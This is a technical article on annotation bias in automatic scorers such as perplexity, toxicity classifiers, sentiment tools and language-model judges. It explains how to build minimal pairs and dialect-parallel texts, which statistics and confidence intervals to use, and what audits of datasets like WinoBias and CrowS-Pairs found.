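# Annotation bias from automatic scorers used as labels or filters

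## What annotation bias is and where automatic scorers enter a dataset

Annotation bias is a systematic difference in the labels given to comparable texts, depending on which group of people the texts mention or which group wrote them. A label is a judgement that a dataset stores with a text, such as whether the text is toxic, positive in sentiment, or good enough to keep. Models learn from these labels and researchers use them to test finished models, so bias in the labels can affect both the models and the tests.

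Researchers first studied annotation bias in human annotators, often crowdworkers who read posts one at a time. Many datasets are now far too large for that, so their builders use automatic scorers, which are programs that give a text a number or a class without a human reading it. The common scorers produce different kinds of output. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given language model, and it starts at 1 and has no upper limit. A toxicity classifier returns a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for text it rates as more likely to be toxic. A sentiment tool places a text on a scale from negative to positive, which runs from −1 to +1 in the popular tool VADER. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives a text with written instructions and returns the kind of output they specify, such as a category or a rating from 1 to 5.

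### The definition as a formula

A definition that covers people and programs alike comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, a survey of the test sets that researchers use to look for bias. Annotation bias, on their account, occurs when annotators or labelling algorithms give different labels to texts with the same meaning because the texts refer to different groups. They measure it as the largest gap between any two groups in the expected label:

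B = max | E[g(x) | A = a₁] − E[g(x) | A = a₂] |

Here x is a text, and g(x) is the label that a person or a program gives it. A is the group, a₁ and a₂ are any two groups, and E is the average over a group's texts. In practice, B is the highest group average minus the lowest. Suppose a toxicity classifier averages 0.12 on a set of sentences about Christians, 0.15 on the same sentences about Jews and 0.21 on the same sentences about Muslims. Then B is 0.09. If the labels are yes or no, coded as 1 and 0, each average is the share of yes labels, and B is the difference between two percentages.

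B is in the units of the label, so its values can't be meaningfully compared across scorers. On RedditBias, a collection of Reddit comments about gender, race, religion and sexual orientation, Zhang and colleagues got a B of about 24,144 with perplexity as the label, whereas a toxicity classifier could never produce a B above 1. B also covers only the two most distant groups, and with many groups and few texts in each, chance alone will increase it. It also omits the direction of the gap, which can differ between properties. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports two experiments with more than 4 million judgements from 19 language models. One experiment used texts containing names typical of different groups. With Asian names, 17 of the models gave higher ratings for intelligence and 18 gave lower ratings for confidence. Finally,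 the formula matches the verbal definition only if the groups' texts are otherwise comparable, because real differences in content also affect the averages.

### The older meaning: who did the labelling

In earlier work, "annotation bias" usually refers to differences between annotators. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, trace it to ambiguous labels and guidelines, and to the annotators' expertise, background and prejudice.

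In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) measured annotation bias in 135,556 hate-speech labels that 8,472 people had given to 39,565 social media posts. For each attribute, such as an age group or a religion, they compared the annotators who had it with everyone else who had labelled the same posts. Of 1,950 combinations of annotator attribute and target group, 900 showed a statistically significant difference. Teenagers and young adults tended to mark less hate than other annotators, while middle-aged people and seniors tended to mark more.

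Giorgi and colleagues measure how labels for the same text vary with the annotator, while Zhang and colleagues measure how the same annotator's labels vary with the group in the text. Either bias can occur without the other. For example, annotators in perfect agreement have none of the first kind, yet they might all mark one dialect as offensive. In a second experiment, Giorgi and colleagues had Solar, an open language model, repeat every annotation while posing as the person who had originally made it, with that person's age, gender, religion and so on in the prompt. Only 65 of the 1,950 combinations now differed significantly, so the persona barely changed the model's labels. This result doesn't show whether the model marks attacks on one group more readily than attacks on another.

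The term "annotator bias" was first used for people and is now also applied to programs that label data. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), researchers looked for it in 17 language models that labelled Bangla hate speech. From here on, annotation bias means a difference in labels or scores that depends on the group a text mentions or the group its author belongs to. Annotators' backgrounds are one cause, since a scorer that learns from one pool's labels can pick up that pool's habits.

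### Three jobs for a scorer

A scorer can enter a dataset project at three points, and the same mistake does different damage at each.

- It can write the labels. ToxiGen is a dataset of statements from the language model GPT-3. As Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues point out in *FairPrism* (2023), its toxic-or-benign labels came from an existing classifier, and people labelled a subset of only 792 examples. A model that learns from such labels takes the classifier's mistakes for the truth.
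- It can decide what stays. Before training a language model, developers score a body of web text and delete whatever lies above a chosen score, the threshold. A mistake here leaves no wrong label to find, because the text is gone.
- It can grade a model's output. BOLD is a set of 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia. A model completes them, and scorers rate the completions for toxicity, sentiment and other properties. A mistake here leaves the training data alone and changes the verdict on the model.

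Zhang and colleagues call bias in grading "differential metric bias" and define it as Δ = E[f(x) | a₁] − E[f(x) | a₂], where f is a scorer whose output lies between 0 and 1. The formula is nearly the same as the one for B, but it compares one pair of groups at a time and keeps the sign. The two biases differ mainly in what the scorer is used for. BOLD comes without labels, so they count any disparity in the scores of its completions as metric bias. RedditBias came with human labels, but they used perplexity in place of those labels, so they count the disparity as annotation bias.

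Where the line falls depends on what counts as the dataset. Fleisig and colleagues include BOLD's completions and the scores given to them, so they list BOLD among the datasets with labels from classifiers. For anyone building a pipeline, the name matters less than which of the three roles the scorer has, and whether it has more than one.

Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has done all three jobs on a large scale. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. In 29 of them it filtered training text for language models, and in 61 it helped to evaluate such models. Some resources use it for more than one job. For RealToxicityPrompts, Perspective labeled the toxicity of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web, and researchers use it again to score what a model writes next. Perspective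 will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the labels it produced and the corpora it filtered will remain.

### Whom a text mentions and who wrote it

An automatic scorer's score can depend on the group a text mentions, the group its author belongs to, or both. For example, "My Muslim neighbour brought us soup" mentions a group without revealing the writer's religion. A post about the weather mentions no group, but if it is written in African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use, its grammar and spelling give clues about who may have written it.

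Researchers often confuse the group a text mentions with the group its author belongs to. The definition in Zhang and colleagues' survey covers only the group a text refers to, but their example, offensive-language labels on tweets in AAE, concerns the group that wrote the text. They rightly decline to compare scores between groups on Bias NLI, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, because a word like "he" or "man" shows only that a text mentions a man. Yet for RealToxicityPrompts they estimate gender from names and conclude that the set has too many "male-authored prompts". That does not follow, because anyone can write a sentence about someone named James.

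The two cases also require different evidence. To test for bias by mentioned group, one can change a word and score the text again. The author's group usually has to be identified from outside the text, and the available substitutes are imperfect. Garg and colleagues describe a widely adopted language model that infers dialect from tweets matched to census data for the places they came from, and a corpus of 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 survey participants who reported their own race or ethnicity. The choice of substitute can change the result. Garg and colleagues report that one team, which annotated race from Twitter profiles, found certain slurs and insults more strongly associated with white authors, contrary to earlier work that had relied on the dialect model.

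### What a score stands in for

Toxicity, unlike the length of a text, can't be measured directly. It is a construct, the property one means to measure, and a score is only a proxy for it. The distinction between a construct and its measurement comes from the social sciences. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied it to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* and argued that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between the two. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) lists language toxicity among its examples of constructs that can't be observed directly.

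Jacobs and Wallach's clearest example comes from US healthcare programs that select patients for extra care. The patients with the greatest needs should benefit most, but need is hard to measure, so many of the models behind these programs predict the cost of a patient's care instead. Cost depends on access to care as well as on health. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs, and only 18% of the patients one model selected for extra care were Black. Even perfect cost predictions could have produced this result, because the error was treating cost as a measure of need.

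An automatic label is a proxy label, a scorer's output used in place of the human judgement one wants. Some scorers approximate that judgement better than others. Perplexity measures something very different from toxicity, and Zhang and colleagues explain its use in toxicity pipelines by its correlation with text that is unusual in style or topic. Jigsaw's Perspective is closer, but its score still does not match toxicity exactly. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for Perspective's annotators let a comment count as toxic if it meets either half of that definition, and the resulting score corresponds neither to how severe a comment is nor to how many people would object to it.

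Human labels are the usual standard for checking a scorer, but they can have a group-dependent error of their own because they combine the judgements of several annotators. Garg and colleagues give the example of a comment that three out of five annotators consider harmless and two consider hateful. A majority vote records only "harmless". If the two belong to the same minority, and this happens repeatedly, the dataset systematically leaves out their view. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) suggests that language models may also leave out minority views, since their training in effect aggregates over many writers.

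### Why more data does not help

Every scorer makes mistakes, and mistakes alone do not amount to bias. What matters is whether they depend on the group. Write a score as a sum:

s = y + b(A) + e

Here y is the value the text should get, b(A) is the average error for texts from group A, and e is a random error with mean zero in every group. If we score n texts from each of two groups, a₁ and a₂, and y has the same average in both, then subtracting the mean score of a₂ from that of a₁ cancels y. This leaves b(a₁) − b(a₂), plus the difference between the groups' average random errors.

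If the random errors are independent and have a standard deviation σ, they typically contribute about σ√(2/n) to the difference, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The group-dependent part does not depend on n. The following values use σ = 0.2 and a group-dependent difference of 0.05.

| Texts per group | Typical random error in the gap | Group-dependent difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
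| 5,000 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| 500,000 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

With only 50 texts per group, it is easy to miss the bias or get its size badly wrong. Increasing the sample to 500,000 makes the estimate almost exact but doesn't reduce the bias itself. Subtracting one group's error from the other's cancels any error they share equally, so a scorer can be too harsh on everyone and still show no gap.

Jacobs and Wallach make the same point with body height. If you measure a person many times with a good ruler, the small errors average out. The errors in heights from dating profiles don't, because both sexes exaggerate, but men do it more often and by more. The average height difference between men and women will therefore come out too large, however many profiles you collect.

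A model trained on the labels learns roughly the average label for each kind of text, so random errors mostly cancel out over many examples. But if an error always goes with a dialect or a group name, the model learns it like any other regularity in the data, and more examples make it easier to learn.

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a framework for proxy labels, compares reliability to low variance and validity to the absence of statistical bias. A program with fixed settings is reliable in this sense because it gives the same text the same score every time, but it can still be biased. Human annotators often show the reverse, with high variance but little overall bias. Giorgi and colleagues found many pairs of annotator groups that disagreed a lot about individual posts, yet neither group marked more hate overall because the disagreements balanced out. When one program labels a whole dataset,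 there is no second annotator whose errors might offset its own.

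## How to build comparable inputs and measure the gap between groups

The gap between two groups' mean scores measures a scorer's bias only if the texts' true values, y in the formula s = y + b(A) + e, have the same average in both groups. An auditor can make the averages equal by changing only the words that mark the group, or by writing the same message in two dialects. In naturally occurring text, the averages usually differ, so someone has to label the texts with their true values.

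### Minimal pairs from templates

A minimal pair is two texts that are identical except for the words that mark the group. Researchers usually produce them from templates, which are sentences with slots. The Equity Evaluation Corpus, a test set for sentiment tools, contains the template "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]". A program puts "my son" in the person slot, then "my daughter", and the auditor compares the two scores. Nothing else has changed, so the swap must have caused any difference. (A language-model judge can rate the same text differently from one call to the next, so its ratings need averaging over several calls.)

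The result may hold only for that wording. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) rewrote seven of the corpus's templates in 40 ways that kept the meaning, for example by replacing a word with a synonym. They tested a sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, for a gender gap under each wording. Thirteen of the 40 rewordings changed the original template's result. In nine, the gap was no longer statistically significant, in three it became significant, and in one it reversed direction. A small change in the gap can be enough to gain or lose significance, so the reversal is the most worrying of these results. Their toxicity test also gave different results across 43 rewordings of five templates, with the disparity in false positives between identity terms falling by 25% and the disparity in false negatives rising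 by 127%.

Newer models may be less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) had two commercial models, one of them GPT-6 Luna, rate places on qualities such as how smart the residents are, and repeated the test on 500 locations with four changes to the wording or the rating scale. Neither model was less biased under the original wording, as it might have been if it had been tuned to the published test. GPT-6 Luna gave lower intelligence ratings to places with higher infant mortality in every version except the one that used place names and a reversed scale, where the correlation was −0.01. An auditor who ran only that version would have missed the bias.

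It is therefore safer to use many templates and check how much each contributes. In Seshadri and colleagues' toxicity set, one template supplied about 72,000 of 75,700 sentences, so it largely decided the overall result. Even a varied set of templates shows only how a group's name affects a scorer's output. It can't show how often that effect occurs in real posts, or how the scorer rates posts by members of the group.

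### The same message in two dialects

To test for bias by author group, an auditor can have each message written in both African American English and standard American English. If the two versions have the same content, a gap between their scores shows that dialect affects the score.

In AAE, "he be working late" means that he usually works late, so translating it as "he is working late" would be a mistake. Translators need to know both varieties, and other speakers of both should confirm that the two versions match in tone as well as meaning. A word can be friendly in one community and insulting in another. If the translator replaces every such word with a neutral one, the test leaves out some of the language most likely to mislead the scorer.

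Grammar, spelling and vocabulary all change between the two versions, so the gap doesn't show which of them affects the score. Scoring intermediate versions, for example with only the spelling changed, can help separate their effects. Parallel texts also can't show how often a scorer flags real posts, because the topics and settings of those posts differ as well.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that Perspective API was more likely to give high toxicity scores to comments in AAE than to other comments. It also cites a classifier that flagged tweets associated with Black authors as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets associated with white authors. In natural posts, differences like these can come from the scorer, the content of the posts, or both.

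### Natural text with human labels

For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments from online forums. People rated every comment for toxicity and labeled 450,000 of them by the identities they mentioned. The raters found 8% of all comments toxic, but 15% of those that mentioned men and 28% of those that mentioned homosexual people. A scorer that agreed with every human label would still flag comments that mentioned homosexual people almost twice as often as those that mentioned men.

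An invented example shows why flag rates alone can't establish bias. A scorer processes 1,000 texts from each of two groups, A and B, and catches 90% of the toxic texts in both. In Case 1, 10% of A's texts and 20% of B's are toxic, and the scorer wrongly flags 5% of the harmless texts in each group. In Case 2, 10% of the texts in both groups are toxic, but the scorer wrongly flags 15% of B's harmless texts.

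| | Case 1, A | Case 1, B | Case 2, A | Case 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Toxic texts flagged | 90 | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 45 | 40 | 45 | 135 |
| Flag rate | 13.5% | 22.0% | 13.5% | 22.5% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 15% |

The flag rates are nearly the same in the two cases, but only Case 2 is annotation bias. In Case 1 the scorer treats comparable texts alike, and B's flag rate is higher because more of B's texts are toxic. The false-positive rate distinguishes the cases because it is calculated only on harmless texts. Precision, the share of flagged texts that are toxic, would mislead here because in Case 1 it is 67% for A and 82% for B, even though the scorer treats both groups the same way.

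This method relies on the human labels being right. Suppose the annotators in Case 2 share the scorer's bias and mark the same 135 harmless texts from B as toxic. B then appears to have 235 toxic texts, of which the scorer flagged 225. The scorer's measured false-positive rate for B is zero, so it appears to be harsher on A.

The choice of annotators can affect the labels. Goyal and colleagues gave the same comments, many of which mentioned Black or LGBTQ people, to three groups of American raters. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and one as neither. The raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on their toxicity labels for comments about these identities. An auditor with labels from several such groups can compute the error rates against each group's labels and see whether the conclusion changes.

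Texts about different groups can also differ in how hard they are to judge. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared two language models with human annotators on about 220,000 labels for offensive language. The annotators' gender and ethnicity explained very little of the variation in whether a model agreed with them (a pseudo-R² of 0.015). Adding the difficulty of the text, the annotator's general strictness and the agreement within the annotator's group raised this to 0.213. The study compared groups of annotators, not texts about different groups, but if texts about one group are more ambiguous, a scorer will make more mistakes on them even if it ignores the group. Comparing texts on which human annotators disagreed to a similar extent reduces this problem.

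Natural text can reveal bias that templates miss. Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective on the human-labelled comments and on 77,000 template sentences. Perspective performed worse on the comments, with larger differences between groups, although the groups with the worst results were much the same in both sets.

### When a program also assigns the group

When a program infers the author's group, its mistakes affect the measured gap. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 harmless posts in AAE and 1,000 harmless posts in other varieties. A toxicity scorer wrongly flags 15% of the AAE posts and 5% of the others. A dialect classifier sorts 80% of each set correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the scorer's. The group it labels AAE contains 800 AAE posts, 120 of them flagged, and 200 other posts, 10 of them flagged. The false-positive rate is 13% in that group and 7% in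 the other, so the measured gap is 6 percentage points instead of 10.

The classifier can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose the scorer wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 non-toxic AAE posts and 100 of 1,000 other non-toxic posts, and the classifier identifies AAE partly by slang that also raises the toxicity score. Suppose it labels 95 of the 100 flagged AAE posts as AAE, but only 705 of the 900 unflagged ones. Among the other posts, it mislabels 40 of the 100 flagged ones and 160 of the 900 unflagged ones as AAE. The classifier correctly labels 80% of each set, yet the scorer's false-positive rate is 13.5% for the posts labelled AAE and 6.5% for the rest.

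Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derived a formula for this error. They work on health care, where US researchers often estimate patients' race from their surnames and neighbourhoods, but the formula applies to any substitute for the true group. For the false-positive rate of group a, in large samples, it is:

measured rate − true rate = [(1 − Fₐ) F ε − Fₐ (1 − F) ε′] / P(a | harmless)

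Here Fₐ is the measured false-positive rate for the group, F is the rate over all texts, and P(a | harmless) is the group's true share of the harmless texts. ε is the average amount by which the classifier overstates group membership among harmless texts that the scorer flags, and ε′ is the same average for harmless texts that the scorer does not flag. In the slang example, the classifier assigns 135 of the 200 flagged posts to AAE when 100 belong there, so ε is 35/200, or 0.175. It assigns 865 of the 1,800 unflagged posts to AAE when 900 belong there, so ε′ is about −0.019. The formula gives 0.035, which is the difference between the measured 13.5% and the true 10%.

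An auditor doesn't normally know ε and ε′, because they depend on the true groups. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest trying a plausible range of values for both and reporting the range of results. They also prefer to weight each text by its probability of belonging to the group, since a yes-or-no assignment discards information. A small sample of texts whose authors have stated their own group would help narrow the range. Such a sample is especially useful for AAE, since many of the posts a dialect classifier selects may not be in AAE.

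### Which statistic to use

The right statistic depends on the available data and on what the scorer is used for.

| Statistic | What it requires | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Paired score gap | Minimal pairs or parallel texts | How far the score moves when only the group changes |
| Cohen's d | Scores for two groups | The gap relative to the usual spread of scores |
| Flag-rate ratio | Scores and a threshold | How many times as often the scorer flags one group |
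| False-positive and false-negative rates | Human labels and a threshold | How often the scorer flags harmless texts or misses toxic ones |
| Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC | Human labels | Whether toxic texts score above harmless ones, within and across groups |

The paired score gap is one group's score minus the other's, averaged over all pairs. Pairing makes small effects much easier to detect. Suppose 100 sentences have scores with a standard deviation of 0.2, and changing the group adds about 0.02 to each score. If we ignore the pairing, the standard error of the gap is about 0.028, which is larger than the gap itself. With pairing, the standard error is only 0.003 if the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.03.

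Cohen's d divides the gap by the pooled standard deviation, √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2), so gaps can be compared across scorers with different scales, such as a sentiment tool and a toxicity classifier. But d can make a trivial gap look large if the scores hardly vary, as often happens with templates. When Zhang and colleagues audited WinoBias, a set of sentences about occupations, one measure of gendered wording differed by only 0.0014 between the two versions, yet d was −0.73. It is best to report d together with the raw gap.

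A pipeline that deletes or labels text when its score passes a threshold can flag two groups at different rates even if their average scores are equal. Suppose all of group A's texts score 0.3, while half of group B's score 0 and half score 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 removes none of A's texts and half of B's. The ratio of the groups' flag rates is therefore a better measure for such a pipeline than a comparison of averages. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of training-data filters and guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, divides each group's flag rate by that of a reference group, such as men or cisgender people. The rates should appear beside the ratio, because a filter that removes 2% of one group's texts and 1% of another's has a ratio of 2 but keeps 98% and 99% of their texts.

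If the threshold isn't fixed yet, or several users will choose their own, the area under the curve (AUC) is useful. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect scorer has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Borkan and colleagues compute it in three ways for each group:

- Subgroup AUC takes both texts from those that mention the group. A low value means that the scorer can't tell toxic from harmless texts about this group.
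- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic texts from the rest of the data with harmless texts about the group. A low value points to false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless texts from the rest of the data with toxic texts about the group. A low value points to false negatives for the group.

On template sentences with the word "homosexual", Perspective's first toxicity model had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0, but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. It separated toxic from harmless sentences containing the word almost perfectly, but more often than not it scored the harmless ones higher than toxic sentences without the word. No single threshold would therefore have worked well for sentences both with and without the word. The BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 in a later version.

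A high AUC doesn't rule out bias at the threshold in use. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so harmless texts about a group can all score too high without lowering it, as long as they score below the toxic ones. Borkan and colleagues' average equality gap is designed to detect such shifts. It compares harmless texts about the group with other harmless texts, or toxic texts with other toxic texts. The gap ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means that neither set tends to score higher. In the later version of Perspective, harmless sentences with the word "bisexual" had a gap of 0.41 despite a BPSN AUC of 0.99. Whether this gap matters depends on the threshold.

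### Confidence intervals and the number of groups

A measured gap needs a confidence interval, particularly if one group is small. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audits a video moderation system for differences between language groups, and its smallest group had only 12 acceptable clips for estimating the false-positive rate. If a system wrongly flags 2 of 12 clips, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, runs from about 5% to 45%. Even if it flags none, the upper limit is 24%.

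Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated how many examples it takes to show with 95% confidence that a system is more accurate for one group. A measured gap of 5 percentage points requires about 11,903. WinoBias has 3,160, which is enough only for gaps of at least 9.75 points. These figures are cautious because they come from a bound that holds for any distribution and assume the largest possible variance. A standard large-sample interval would need about 1,540 examples, half from each group, even with error rates near 50%. An auditor would need about twice that many to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points.

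These calculations assume that the examples are independent, but sentences from one document or template are not, because they share most of their content. To account for this when measuring agreement between filters, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* uses the bootstrap, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data, and it resamples whole documents rather than single sentences. The equivalent for a template test is to resample whole templates. A set of 75,000 sentences from five templates gives precise results for those five, but very little information about other wordings.

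Comparing many groups produces false alarms. Twenty groups make 190 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about nine or ten will look significantly different even if the scorer treats all groups alike. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Alipour and colleagues use, limits the chance of even one false alarm. With m comparisons, it checks the smallest p-value against 0.05/m, the next against 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* uses, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and reports the differences with the k smallest p-values. It detects more real gaps, so it suits a broad search, while Holm–Bonferroni is better when a single false alarm would be a serious problem.

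Zhang and colleagues' formula for annotation bias uses the largest gap between any two groups, which tends to overstate the true gap, especially when there are many groups. Suppose a scorer's true false-positive rate is 10% in every group, and the auditor has 50 harmless texts from each. On average, the highest measured rate will exceed the lowest by about 5 points with two groups, 13 points with ten and 18 points with forty, all by chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in six common summaries of group differences, including the variance and the ratio of the highest to the lowest rate. A scorer can therefore seem more biased by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands.

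For the variance between groups, Lum and colleagues can calculate the excess exactly:

expected measured variance = true variance + average of σₖ²

Here σₖ is the standard error of group k's measured rate. For a false-positive rate r from n harmless texts, σₖ² is about r(1 − r)/n. Subtracting the average σₖ² corrects the variance estimate, but an ordinary bootstrap still gives wrong intervals because resampling adds a second round of chance variation to the one already in the sample. In simulations with 100 groups, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true variance between 0% and 68% of the time. When Lum and colleagues subtracted both rounds of variation, the intervals contained it between 93% and 99.7% of the time. On census data about income, their method also removed an apparently clear difference between racial groups in how often a model correctly identified high earners.

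Each group's rate and interval are still necessary, because a variance doesn't show which group the scorer treats badly. If the auditor picks the widest gap for a significance test, the test has to account for that choice. A simple way is to find the pair of groups with the widest gap in one half of the data and test that pair in the other half.

### Audits of WinoBias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs

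Zhang and colleagues ran toxicity, sentiment and other scorers over several sets of controlled sentences. One set, WinoBias, tests whether a system assumes, for example, that "she" refers to a secretary rather than a physician. The toxicity gap on WinoBias was about 0.0008 and the sentiment gap was about 0.0005. Another set, Winogender, has 720 sentences, in which the same templates appear with "he", "she" and "they". The sentiment gap between "he" and "she" was zero, and the largest toxicity gap between any two pronouns was 0.0031 (Cohen's d = 0.07).

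The significance tests for WinoBias deserve little weight. The survey describes them as comparing "she" with "he" in its text, but stereotypical with anti-stereotypical sentences in its table. The rank test's p-values are all 0.667 or 1.000, as expected if each side had only about two values, so the survey may have compared averages of whole files rather than individual sentences. Still, the gaps are tiny in both datasets, which suggests that changing a pronoun in a bland sentence about work hardly affects these scorers. This doesn't show how they treat words such as "homosexual", which strongly affected the scores from Perspective's early model.

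The third dataset, *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020), contains 1,508 pairs of sentences about stereotypes, in nine categories. Crowdworkers wrote a sentence about a disadvantaged group that either expressed or contradicted a stereotype. They then copied it and changed only the words that identified the group, so that the copy described an advantaged group. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the score of the less stereotypical sentence in each pair from that of the more stereotypical one.

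| Scorer | Mean gap, all 1,508 pairs | Mean gap in the most affected category |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.021 | 0.236 (physical appearance, 63 pairs) |
| Sentiment | −0.039 | −0.43 (socioeconomic status, 172 pairs) |

The overall averages hide most of the effect. The physical-appearance pairs are only 4% of the set but account for nearly half of the overall toxicity gap. The socioeconomic pairs account for more than the whole sentiment gap, since the remaining pairs average slightly above zero. The survey reports no significant overall gap for either scorer, but its test results for sentiment can't be right as printed. The mean gap is negative and the t-value is positive, but in a paired test the two must have the same sign.

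It is also unclear how much of the toxicity gap is bias. One pair consists of a sentence claiming that fat people can never really be attractive and an otherwise identical sentence about thin people. People use the remark about fat people as a real insult, so a careful human might well rate it as more toxic. If so, part of the 0.236 gap reflects a real difference in toxicity. Measuring how much would require human toxicity ratings for both sentences in each pair.

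The direction of the subtraction also varies between pairs. The more stereotypical sentence is about the disadvantaged group when a pair expresses a stereotype, but about the advantaged group when it contradicts one. About 39% of the pairs in the gender category contradict a stereotype. If mentioning the disadvantaged group raised every score by the same amount, the average gap would be only about a fifth of that amount, because the two kinds of pairs would partly cancel out. A measure of bias by mentioned group should therefore always subtract the advantaged group's score from the disadvantaged group's.

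Zhang and colleagues also report an annotation bias of 0.3431 in the human labels of CrowS-Pairs. This is the difference between the share of disability pairs labelled as expressing a stereotype (95%) and the share of gender pairs (60.69%). With 60 disability pairs and 262 gender pairs, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.26 to 0.42, so chance can't explain it. But the two sets of pairs aren't comparable, because the crowdworkers decided for themselves whether to write a stereotype or contradict one, and then labelled what they had written. If they contradicted stereotypes more often when writing about gender, the gap would appear even if every label were correct. Gender and disability are also categories of pairs rather than groups of people, and each contains sentences about both advantaged and disadvantaged groups. To test for annotation bias, researchers would have to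 give annotators comparable sentences about different groups and see whether their labels differed.

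## Perplexity as a label or filter

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Computing it takes little compute and no human labels. Fluency filters remove text with high perplexity because it may be garbled, so they can wrongly discard the work of groups whose writing tends to score high. AI-text detectors often use low perplexity as a sign of machine writing, which can lead them to flag people whose own writing tends to score low.

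### The formula and the effect of one rare word

A language model divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text with N tokens, d₁ to d_N:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = exp(log-perplexity)

If a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each token in a ten-token text, the perplexity is 10, as if the model had to choose among ten equally likely tokens at every step. If one of those probabilities falls to 0.0001, the perplexity doubles to about 20. In a 100-token text, the same drop raises the perplexity only from 10 to about 10.7.

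This sensitivity can bias the score according to which group a text mentions. Suppose one group's name is 100 times less probable than the other's in a minimal pair of N-token texts, and all the other tokens keep their probabilities. The text with the rarer name then has a perplexity 100^(1/N) times as high, which is 1.58 times for 10 tokens and 1.05 times for 100. Short texts about a group that the model's training text seldom mentions will therefore have higher perplexity, even if they are fluent.

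### What else changes the score

A text's perplexity depends on the model used to compute it. *SynthCoder* (2025), which describes the training of a code-completion model, discards the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity, because the model already predicts them well, and the 5% with the highest, because they contain more errors. The same example can score differently under different models, so the developers build a separate corpus for each model family. Perplexity also depends on which model wrote the text. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026), a study of AI-text detection in Czech, scored texts with a small Llama model. Texts by a larger Llama model had a mean log-perplexity of 1.97, compared with 2.13 for texts by GPT-4o, probably because the larger Llama model belongs to the same family as the scorer.

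Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a ten-word sentence a total probability of 10⁻²⁰. If one model splits it into 10 tokens, the perplexity is 100. If the other splits it into 20, the perplexity is 10. Dividing the total log-probability by the number of characters or bytes is a better way to compare models with different vocabularies. Tokenisation can also matter within a single model, because an unfamiliar name or spelling usually breaks into more pieces than a common word. The first piece may be very improbable and the later ones almost certain, so the extra pieces can raise or lower the sentence's perplexity.

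Errors seem to raise perplexity. Al Ali and colleagues found that grammar errors lower the probability of the tokens in a misspelt word. Perplexity can't distinguish a typing error from a dialect spelling, because both are improbable to a model trained mostly on standard spelling.

Length affects how predictable a text is, as well as how much each word weighs. The opening tokens are hard to predict because the model has little context for them, and a short text consists mostly of opening tokens. Al Ali and colleagues therefore ignore the predictions for the first 50 tokens and cut off each text at 512 tokens.

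Domain can affect perplexity more than the writer's group does. In the Czech study, human-written text had a mean log-perplexity of 3.30 in a corpus of magazines, books and newspapers, 2.82 in online news and 2.40 on Wikipedia. The gap between the corpus and Wikipedia is about three times the gap between native and non-native essays in the same study. Al Ali and colleagues suspect that Wikipedia and online news score low because the model had seen such text in training.

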